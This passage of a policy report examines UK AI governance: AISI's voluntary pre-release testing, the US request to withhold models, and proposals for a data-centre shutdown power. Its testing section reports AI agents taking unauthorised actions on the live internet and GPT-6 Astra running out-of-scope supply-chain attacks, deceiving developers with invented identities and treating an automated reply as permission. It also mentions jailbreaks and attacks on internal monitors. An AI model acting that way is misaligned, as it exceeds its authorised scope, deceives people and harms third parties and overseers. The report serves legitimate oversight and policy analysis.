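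The critics agreed that the government was doing too little and disagreed about nearly everything else:

- Lord Tarassenko had drafted a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, but it was not drawn in the ballot that allocates time for such bills.
- Harper opposed a single regulator and wanted a short Act obliging existing ones to follow common principles.
- Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, wanted a committee of both Houses to examine a bill before its introduction.
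- Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, preferred a commission like the one that Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s, and she warned against hurried emergency legislation.

A minister who wanted to do nothing could cite this disagreement as a reason to wait. It was a weaker excuse for failing to consult, since governments usually sort out such differences by consultation.

Campaigners also appeared to have public support. City AM reported YouGov figures in September 2025 showing that nearly four in five people supported a UK AI regulator, 96 per cent wanted audits of powerful systems, 95 per cent wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI, and 90 per cent wanted developers to get approval before training frontier models. Three-quarters backed statutory powers for AISI, and nine per cent trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. The newspaper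 did not give the sample size, the question wording or the poll's sponsor. These details matter because results above 90 per cent are rare on any political subject and may leave out people who answered "don't know". It is also strange that more people wanted approval for training than wanted a regulator, which would presumably have to give that approval.

In the June debate, Clement-Jones cited Ada Lovelace Institute research which found that 89 per cent of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and that 48 per cent rejected lighter rules as a way of keeping pace with other countries. He did not give the sample size or the wording. The second figure is more useful to ministers because it weighs regulation against keeping pace with other countries, and opposition to lighter rules fell just short of half. The polls probably show that most people like the idea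 of a regulator, but they give little indication of how many would change their vote over it, which may be why two years of such figures did not persuade the government.

### What the government advanced instead

The government's main legislative offer in May 2026 was the Regulating for Growth Bill, whose purpose was almost the opposite of the missing AI bill's. Lloyd told peers that it would create "sandboxing" powers across the economy. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a business can test a new product under relaxed rules, prove that it works and then expand. It can make a regulator more willing to approve something unfamiliar, such as an AI tool for hospitals. Clement-Jones objected that, according to the government's briefing notes, ministers could permanently disapply a law after a successful trial. He feared a "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers change Acts of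 Parliament by regulations. The bill's text was not yet available, so he was criticising the government's intention. Whatever the final wording, sandboxes help companies that want relief from existing rules, and frontier developers had no such rules to escape.

Ministers otherwise relied on the existing regulators. In January 2026 they asked 19 of them to each publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI, much as the Conservatives had done two years before. The Regulatory Innovation Office, set up by Labour in 2024, paid for trials, including one of a tool the medicines regulator was developing to predict how heart drugs interact. The government also launched a fund for British AI companies and designated "AI growth zones". The nearest thing to a safety measure before Parliament was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which obliges operators of important services to manage risks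 to their systems, whatever the cause. Lloyd said the bill was deliberately written without naming particular technologies.

Ministers may have been less sure of this approach in private than they sounded in Parliament. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Starmer's ministers had explored making pre-release testing compulsory, the short bill's main duty, but that the work had lapsed before he left office.

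## What AISI could test without legal powers, 2024 to 2026

Compulsory testing would have turned something Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing voluntarily into a legal duty. AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release, and it continued through every postponement of the bill. Its record is the best available evidence on whether voluntary cooperation can substitute for a law.

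### The models it tested before release

AISI's first published results, in May 2024, came from finished products. It had tested five models that were already public and found all of them highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety rules, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Any government can test a public model. Earlier testing needs the developer's consent, and there is public confirmation that AISI had it for these models:

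- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, mentioned the test in a post that appears in Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).
- The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI tested both jointly with its American counterpart and published the results in November and December 2024.
- Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. AISI used a pre-release snapshot to look for misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended.
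- Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, in the first half of 2026. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have them before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).
- GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. A Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed the test in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

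Every model on the list comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, though the list may be incomplete because AISI published only a selection of its results. AISI has also tested Google's Gemini, and it announced partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. AISI's index of posts lists no pre-release test of a model from Meta, Amazon, xAI or Mistral AI, all of which signed the Seoul commitments. Outsiders cannot check whether those companies refused.

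### How much the companies let it see

Customers get a model together with its protections, including classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Testers who want to know what the model itself can do need a version with the classifiers off, and AISI had such versions from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that were not on sale, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. With GPT-6 Astra it could also read the model's reasoning, the text a model writes for itself while it works on a task. Another AISI team attacked monitoring systems that customers never see, which companies run internally to catch misbehaving models.

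This kind of access is also risky for the companies. In 10 of the 122 runs in that July test, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. OpenAI said AISI had disabled the classifiers and opened an internet connection to match the conditions of a human attacker. OpenAI had no legal duty to take part and could reasonably have withdrawn after that, but it let AISI test GPT-6 Astra about a month later.

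It is harder to establish how long AISI gets with each model, because AISI and the companies usually announce tests without saying how long they took. In early September the Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week", so some of the work probably ran close to the launch. AISI published its findings on the model's conduct on 28 September, 25 days after the release, and the results of a harder hacking test on 1 December. OpenAI's customers could not see either set of results before publication, though OpenAI may have had them sooner.

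### Three evaluations from 2026

AISI's most detailed results concern hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, describes a test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It completed the attack three times, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

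OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. It also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

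Ten attempts are too few to rank models that perform so similarly. The short expert-level tasks don't settle the ranking either. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of them and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, but AISI had reported 73 per cent for Mythos Preview in April. The Last Ones also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Developers can run tests like this on their own models but not on a rival's model with its safeguards off, so only an outside body can make these comparisons.

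AISI next spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The model starts without login details and has to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short one more, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help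 Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Zero Energy has its own weaknesses as evidence. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence body, cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

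AISI's September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra tested the model's conduct more than its skill. AISI gave it a security task in a simulation, limited which systems it could attack, and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra completed one against software outside the limits in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes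 treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's classifiers, which are meant to block such attacks, were off. AISI's main reservation was that the model might have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation. The result still matters because OpenAI had reported something close to the opposite. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Both findings could be right, since ordinary coding gives a model few occasions to attack anyone. But customers who relied on OpenAI's tests would not have known about the behaviour AISI found.

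### The interruption of September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed this in a letter to the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear at the time that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The letter is the firmest official evidence of an interruption in AISI's access, but it doesn't give Anthropic's reason for the limit. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI was able to test Mythos 5, even though that model had also gone only to selected American organisations.

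The committee had already had trouble getting answers from AISI, which has no statutory duty to report to Parliament. On 7 September it wrote to de Zoete to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

A possible cause emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. The American official said the White House wanted to ensure American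 systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Officials on both sides therefore support the account, but none gave their names. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and no official statement establishes that AISI lacked access to the three models of 22 September. The stated policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US officials had finished their own review by then.

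Politico described a request rather than an order, but the companies had good reason to comply. In June the US government had imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that cut off foreign users, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July.

The Telegraph then reported, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The UK government attributed this to work with developers and the US government, according to WAM (2026). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes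 Narayan as saying that Britain had worked to "retain" access, a word that does not acknowledge any loss.

Argon was a weak example of restored access, because Google was not one of the companies in Politico's report and had announced the model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. Narayan spoke about six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1, and his statement does not establish that AISI ever received that model. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, published in December, are better evidence that access to OpenAI's models continued. When a reporter asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

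### Whether a law would have kept access open

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to how much the companies allowed. A statute could require developers to submit a model, but it would be difficult to make their engineers helpful by law. AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and one of AISI's computer scientists said that the companies try to fix the problems and then report back. Safeguards have also shown signs of improvement. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's rules, but needed several hours with the next generation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen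 their safeguards, so the improvement was not all due to AISI, which could still get past the protections of every system it tested.

De Zoete made the same case after the Mythos 5.1 refusal, crediting AISI's "trusted relationships" for its access to models that mark big advances (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). His argument holds as long as the companies are free to cooperate. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the refusal that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the refusal a "worrying precedent" and argued that AISI had more capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the US government why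 the White House had reportedly removed two of CAISI's leaders and why CAISI could not publish its assessments. If AISI lost access, there might be no government tester able to publish independent findings on American models.

A British testing law would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered the model only to approved American organisations, so a duty tied to release in Britain would not have applied. Even a wider duty might not have required British testing if it had accepted tests by the American institute, a possibility Kyle's wording left open. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given access to comparable US organisations.

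The law could have made more difference to the models of 22 September, which went on general release. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had a legal duty to Britain, while the White House had only made a request. They could have cited that duty to decline the request, or delayed their British launches until the US review was over. But if Washington had replaced its request with export restrictions, as it did in June, the companies could not lawfully have sent the models to AISI. Britain could then have kept the untested models off its own market, but AISI would have learned nothing about them, and people abroad could still have used them against British networks.

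The European Union, which has a binding AI Act, is a rough comparison. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to TNW. The Act gives its powers over such models to the European Commission, not ENISA, so the case doesn't show what legal compulsion could achieve. But it does suggest that an AI law does not bring quick access to American models.

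Britain got its access back by lobbying. A statutory duty might have given Narayan more leverage, since he could have offered to relax it in return for early access. It might also have made Washington less willing to help. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so foreign testing could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

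## The June 2026 proposal to let ministers shut down data centres and AI systems

AISI's tests could show ministers that a model was dangerous, but they gave nobody the power to stop it. The short bill, as Kyle described it, would not have provided that power either. In the spring of 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP from Leeds, proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, a building full of the computers on which AI models run, or of an AI system running inside it. There was no AI bill to amend, so he proposed this as an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Cyber Bill).

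Ministers introduced the Cyber Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025. They carried it over into the new session in May 2026, and it reached report stage on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

### What the Cyber Bill would regulate

The Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which Britain made to implement an EU directive and kept after Brexit. A minister told the Lords, in a debate published by Westminster Brief, that the regulations apply to operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers. These organisations must manage risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents to a regulator.

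Part 2 of the Bill would extend those duties to data centres, to companies that control large amounts of electricity demand, and to managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the data centres. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), ministers set the thresholds to cover sites whose disruption would do the most harm. The duties would apply to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Any site large enough to train a frontier model would easily exceed both thresholds.

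Regulators could also designate a company as a critical supplier. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had in mind firms like Synnovis, a pathology company whose systems criminals attacked in 2024, disrupting blood tests at London hospitals. According to Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus*, the supplier must rely on network and information systems to provide its goods or services, an incident affecting those systems must be capable of disrupting essential, digital or managed services, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in some part of the country. A company that supplied a frontier model to hospitals or power companies might one day meet these conditions, but the designation would help in an emergency only if a regulator had already made it.

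Part 3 would let ministers extend the scheme by regulations, without another Act. They could add new sectors and, under clause 29(1), make regulations about "security or operational compromises" of the systems involved. That phrase seems wide enough to cover accidental failures as well as attacks. The government's memorandum on the Bill, published by UK Parliament, gives the purposes of these regulations as identifying, managing and reducing the risk of a compromise and limiting the harm it does. Under clause 30, ministers could require regulated organisations to take specific steps, report on certain matters and, if based abroad, appoint a UK representative, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026). Sobel attached his proposal to clause 29.

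### Directions for national security

Because regulations take time to make, Part 4 would give ministers a quicker power for particular threats. Clause 43 would let the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, give a direction to any organisation regulated under the 2018 rules as amended, including data centre operators and critical suppliers as well as the older sectors. Narayan explained the test to the MPs examining the Bill in February 2026 (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). A compromise of the organisation's network and information systems, or the threat of one, must put national security at risk, and the direction must be "necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security".

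A direction could require an organisation to manage its systems in a certain way, hand over information, bring in a skilled person to help it comply, or remove, disable or modify goods and facilities. The list is open-ended because ministers wanted to be able to respond to threats that nobody had foreseen. Narayan gave the example of an energy company having to clear a hostile state's hackers out of its network before they attack. Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative, asked whether the minister could make a wind farm operator remove a switch that let a foreign power turn the turbines off. Narayan would not judge a specific case but thought the power was broadly meant for that sort of situation.

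The Secretary of State could withhold the reasons for a direction, or skip consulting the organisation, on national security grounds. Under clause 44 a direction would override the organisation's other legal duties, so it could forbid a company to report an incident it would normally have to report. An organisation that disobeyed would risk a fine of up to £17 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

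Clause 55 would require the Secretary of State to lay each direction before Parliament, unless doing so "would be contrary to the interests of national security". Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, objected that MPs might never learn that a secret direction existed. His concern was reasonable, since the secret directions are likely to be the ones that most need checking. He wanted ministers to report each use of the power to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, but Narayan preferred general parliamentary scrutiny. When Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament would be able to examine redacted directions, Narayan said yes, and Spencer raised that answer again in a point of order two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

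In August Baroness Lloyd tabled government amendments to the Bill's description of these powers. The amendments appear in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

### What Sobel's clause said

New Clause 12, Sobel's last-resort clause, said that regulations under clause 29(1) "may" give the Secretary of State a shutdown power. It did not require ministers to make those regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could have accepted the clause and never made them. The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

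If ministers did make the regulations, the Secretary of State could order a shutdown in an "AI security or operational emergency". That would require reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. There is a security or operational compromise of at least one relevant network and information system.
2. The use or operation of an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously.
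3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant weakening of national security, defence or intelligence, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

The test was easier to meet than the word "catastrophic" suggests. A gang that used a chatbot to write the software for an attack on several hospitals might satisfy all three parts, because the AI would have contributed to the compromise and the attack could disrupt an essential service on a large scale. Shutting down the chatbot's data centre would probably not help the hospitals, because the gang's software would already be in their systems. Unlike Part 4, the clause did not explicitly require a direction to be necessary and proportionate, the test Narayan relied on to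 defend Part 4. The general law would still have required ministers to act reasonably.

The Secretary of State would have had to lay a report before Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, giving the direction and the reasons for it. Ministers would also have had to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause made no exception for national security, so it was stricter than Part 4 on this point. It would also have required a report every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including attacks by states and criminals, and AI systems that could escape human oversight.

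Much of the clause was about preparation. The regulations would have to place four kinds of requirement on the operators of data centres used to train, deploy or run AI systems:

- They must have the technical equipment needed to carry out a shutdown.
- They must provide a secure channel through which the Secretary of State can reach them.
- They must hold regular emergency exercises to check that they can receive an order safely and act on it.
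- After a shutdown they must report on the incident and take measures to stop it happening again before they reopen.

An operator that broke any of these requirements would commit an offence, for which the clause set no penalty. The regulations could also let the Secretary of State, or someone acting for the minister, close the premises, turn systems off or take any other action needed to control the risk from an AI emergency, if they reasonably believed that the operator had committed the offence, was committing it or might be about to. The minister would then have to give the operator written notice with reasons and tell it of its right to apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation.

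These safeguards are inconsistent. An emergency shutdown would have to be reported to Parliament, but the clause gave the operator no special right to go to the High Court, so it would have to challenge the decision by ordinary judicial review. An operator closed for failing to install the equipment would have the High Court route, but nobody would have to report its closure to Parliament. The offence covers failures of preparation and does not expressly cover refusing to obey a shutdown order. The regulations could have dealt with each of these points. Government lawyers usually correct such faults when ministers accept a backbencher's idea, but ministers did not accept this one.

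Eleven MPs co-sponsored Sobel's clause. Seven were Labour, including Dawn Butler and John McDonnell, a former shadow chancellor on the left of the party. Two were Conservatives, the former science minister George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, and the others were Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. That is an unusual range of opinion for so few people, but twelve MPs out of 650 could not put much pressure on a government with a large majority. The campaign group ControlAI had worked on the clause with Sobel. The government had not endorsed it when Computer Weekly reported on it in May.

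### The Commons debate

Sobel had already made the main argument on 2 June, in a debate on national emergencies. He said that data centres are now part of the country's critical infrastructure, yet Britain cannot "pull the plug" if an AI system mounts a dangerous cyberattack or takes over the data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He thought most people would be surprised to learn that there was "no big red button". The power would be a last resort against cyberattacks driven by AI and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. Ministers could use it when things went wrong, or when there was enough evidence that they would.

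MPs considered the clause on 16 June with many other amendments. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel said he chose data centres because almost all digital activity relies on the equipment inside them, some specialise in developing and running AI, and Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market. He added that the government can regulate the buildings because they are in Britain, for instance by setting cybersecurity standards.

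The MPs who spoke before Sobel were mostly concerned with other things. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, wanted the Bill to cover carmakers, food retailers and councils, after an attack on Jaguar Land Rover that cost an estimated £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a Conservative, wanted to stop British authorities sharing data with countries that do not hold fair trials. When MPs discussed kill switches, they worried about ones that other people controlled. One said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses they had bought from China. A shutdown mechanism in every large British data centre would raise the same worry, since hackers who took control of it could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Sobel's clause dealt with this only by requiring the channel from the minister to be secure and the exercises to test that orders could arrive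 safely.

The speech most relevant to whether a UK shutdown power would work came from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. She said that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft together hold 70 to 80 per cent of the UK public cloud market, and that foreign governments can interfere with services Britain depends on. Her example was the US government's recent decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The US government could therefore already cut British users off from a model, but UK ministers had no clear power to shut one down.

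Another amendment would have required the national team that receives reports of cyber incidents to pass AISI the technical details of any incident that materially involved machine learning within 72 hours. In October, the government tabled its own clause on cyber incidents involving AI.

MPs voted on only three proposals that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026):

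| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy on dependence on foreign technology | 77 | 255 |
| A register of hostile states, to inform Part 4 directions | 151 | 258 |
| A bar on sharing data with countries that do not guarantee a fair trial | 162 | 246 |

New Clause 12 did not go to a vote. MPs gave the Bill its third reading without a division, and it reached the Lords the next day without a last-resort power. Lord Clement-Jones tabled a similar proposal there in September, and the government publicly rejected it. A government spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", since blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). Officials added that they were considering whether the most serious risks called for further targeted measures.

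### Which AI systems the clause would have reached

The clause would have worked better against the first of Sobel's two threats than against the second, because it defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers and operators of essential services. A model still in training is not available to either group. If such a model got out of its developer's control and attacked a power company, the second part of the test would not be met. The Secretary of State could then order neither the model's shutdown nor the closure of the whole data centre, because the same test applies to both kinds of order.

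Many other models would fall outside the definition. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, so the clause would not have applied to it even if it had run on computers in Britain. If a company used a powerful model only among its own staff, a court would have to decide whether those staff were a "substantial number". It is harder to say whether the definition would cover the AI agents that misbehaved in AISI's July test, because AISI was running unsold versions of models closely related to products on general sale.

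The duties on operators were wider than the shutdown power. They applied to data centres used for training, so a company training a model in Britain would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. Yet the model's behaviour would not have given the minister lawful grounds to order a shutdown. Adding a few words to the definition would have corrected this, but would also have made the clause more controversial by giving ministers power over unreleased products.

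ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the clause could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The word appears only in the list of subjects for the six-monthly reports. The list covers AI that could act on its own to undermine national security, get out of human control and destabilise international relations, and it counts so-called superintelligent AI as part of that group. It describes this wider group without defining superintelligence, and it has no effect on when ministers may order a shutdown. The clause would have required ministers to report on the development of superintelligence but would not have given them the power to stop it.

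The clause also requires systems to have been compromised already, although Sobel said the power would be available when there was enough evidence that things would go wrong. A minister could act before a catastrophe happened, but could not use the power to prevent an attack that AISI expected next week on systems that were still sound.

Models hosted abroad would be hard to stop. The definition of a data centre comes from the 2018 regulations as the Bill would amend them, and those regulate services in the UK. Ministers could not in any case shut down a data centre in Virginia. A company that runs its model in several countries could serve British users from overseas within minutes of a British site shutting down, and a model with published weights would be even harder to stop.

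The government was therefore right in September about the limits of a shutdown power, but those limits are a weak argument against having one. Shutting down a British data centre would end an attack that depended on that centre's computers, or at least force the attacker to set up elsewhere, which might give a hospital or an electricity company time to defend itself. It would do very little about the dangers people associate with superintelligence, because a developer could train a superintelligent system in another country.

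A stronger objection, which the September statement did not make, is the damage that a shutdown would do. Large data centres serve many customers, including hospitals, banks and government departments. Cutting the power to one could cause the large-scale disruption of essential services that the clause classed as catastrophic. Shutting down a single AI system would do much less harm, but many data centre operators rent out space and electricity and have no control over their tenants' software. They could cut off a tenant's machines, but only the tenant could switch off one model and leave the others running.

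### What Part 4 could already do

Even without Sobel's clause, Part 4 would have given ministers some of this power. If an AI agent broke into the management systems of a British data centre and started taking over its machines, the centre's own systems would be compromised and the risk to national security would be plain, so the Secretary of State could direct the operator to disable the affected equipment. Part 4 was arguably better suited than the last-resort clause to the takeover of data centres that Sobel feared. Ministers could use it earlier, because the threat of a compromise is enough, and it would apply whether the model was on sale or still in training.

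Ministers' powers would be less clear if a model running normally in one company's data centre attacked someone else's network. They could direct the victim, if it were a regulated organisation, to disconnect or repair its systems. But Narayan described the power as one for cases where the regulated organisation's own systems had been compromised or were under threat. The data centre itself would be working properly, so a court might well find that ministers had no power to direct it. Sobel's clause covered this case, because it allowed an order against the place where the AI was running even when the damage was elsewhere.

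His last-resort clause also covered dangers that are hard to describe as matters of national security. If an AI system that managed hospital records failed without an attack and put thousands of patients at risk, a minister might hesitate to issue a national security direction. The clause would have applied if the harm was severe enough and had begun with a compromise of a relevant system.

Part 4 deals with the developer better than the last-resort clause, which covered data centres and the systems inside them but placed no duties on the company that built the model. If a regulator designated an AI company as a critical supplier, Part 4 would apply to it, and the Secretary of State could then tell the company to disable or modify its own service. This would be more precise than cutting the power to a building. Such an instruction would also formally cover a service the company ran from abroad,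 though an American company might consult its own government before obeying.

Ministers could probably have required the equipment and exercises without Sobel's clause. Clause 29 already allows regulations to reduce the harm that a compromise causes, which seems to cover requiring data centres to be able to isolate or shut down machines in an emergency. But ministers would still have lacked a clear power to order a shutdown at a site whose own systems had not been compromised. For that they would have had to use emergency regulations, made under an Act that long predates frontier AI.

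## How the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would work in an AI emergency

Emergency regulations are temporary laws that the government can make without asking Parliament first. The power comes from Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which applies across the UK. Part 1 requires bodies such as the emergency services and utility companies to plan for disasters. Part 2 does not mention AI or cyberattacks, but it defines an emergency by the harm people face, whatever the cause. This definition was deliberately broad. According to the Bennett School (2020), a public policy school at Cambridge, Douglas Alexander listed new technologies among the novel threats facing the country when he presented the bill to MPs, along with flooding, international terrorism and nuclear weapons.

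### What counts as an emergency

Section 19 covers three kinds of emergency. The first is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the UK or any part of it. The second is one that threatens serious damage to the environment through biological, chemical or radioactive contamination or the destruction of plants and animals. The third is war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security.

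Most AI emergencies would have to qualify through human welfare, for which the Act has a closed list of harms. The event must involve, cause or be capable of causing at least one of these:

- deaths
- illness or injury
- people losing their homes
- damage to property
- interruptions to the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- breakdowns in communications
- breakdowns in transport
- disruption of health services

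The Act's definition of an emergency covers most of what people fear from a cyberattack carried out by AI, and an engineered disease would also meet it easily. It leaves out some serious harms. If an AI system stole defence secrets or interfered with an election and nobody was hurt, ministers would have to show that this might lead to one of the listed harms, or that it amounted to war or terrorism. Loss of control of an AI system is not on the list either, so it would count only through its consequences. The Secretary of State can make an order adding the disruption of other supplies, systems or services to the list, but both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft first, so this power could help ministers prepare for a crisis but would be of little use during one.

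The Act's definition of an emergency has two advantages for ministers dealing with AI. First, they would not have to prove who or what was responsible. In the first hours of an attack, officials may not know whether a criminal gang, a foreign state or a program acting by itself is behind it. Alex Sobel's last-resort clause, by contrast, required grounds to believe that an AI system had at least contributed. Second, the event can take place outside the UK as long as it threatens serious damage in the UK, so an attack from foreign servers would qualify.

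The Act does not define "serious damage". The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* gives examples of the intended scale, including major natural disasters and an industrial accident as bad as Chernobyl. An AI system that disrupted one hospital for an afternoon would fall far short of that, even though it had disrupted a health service.

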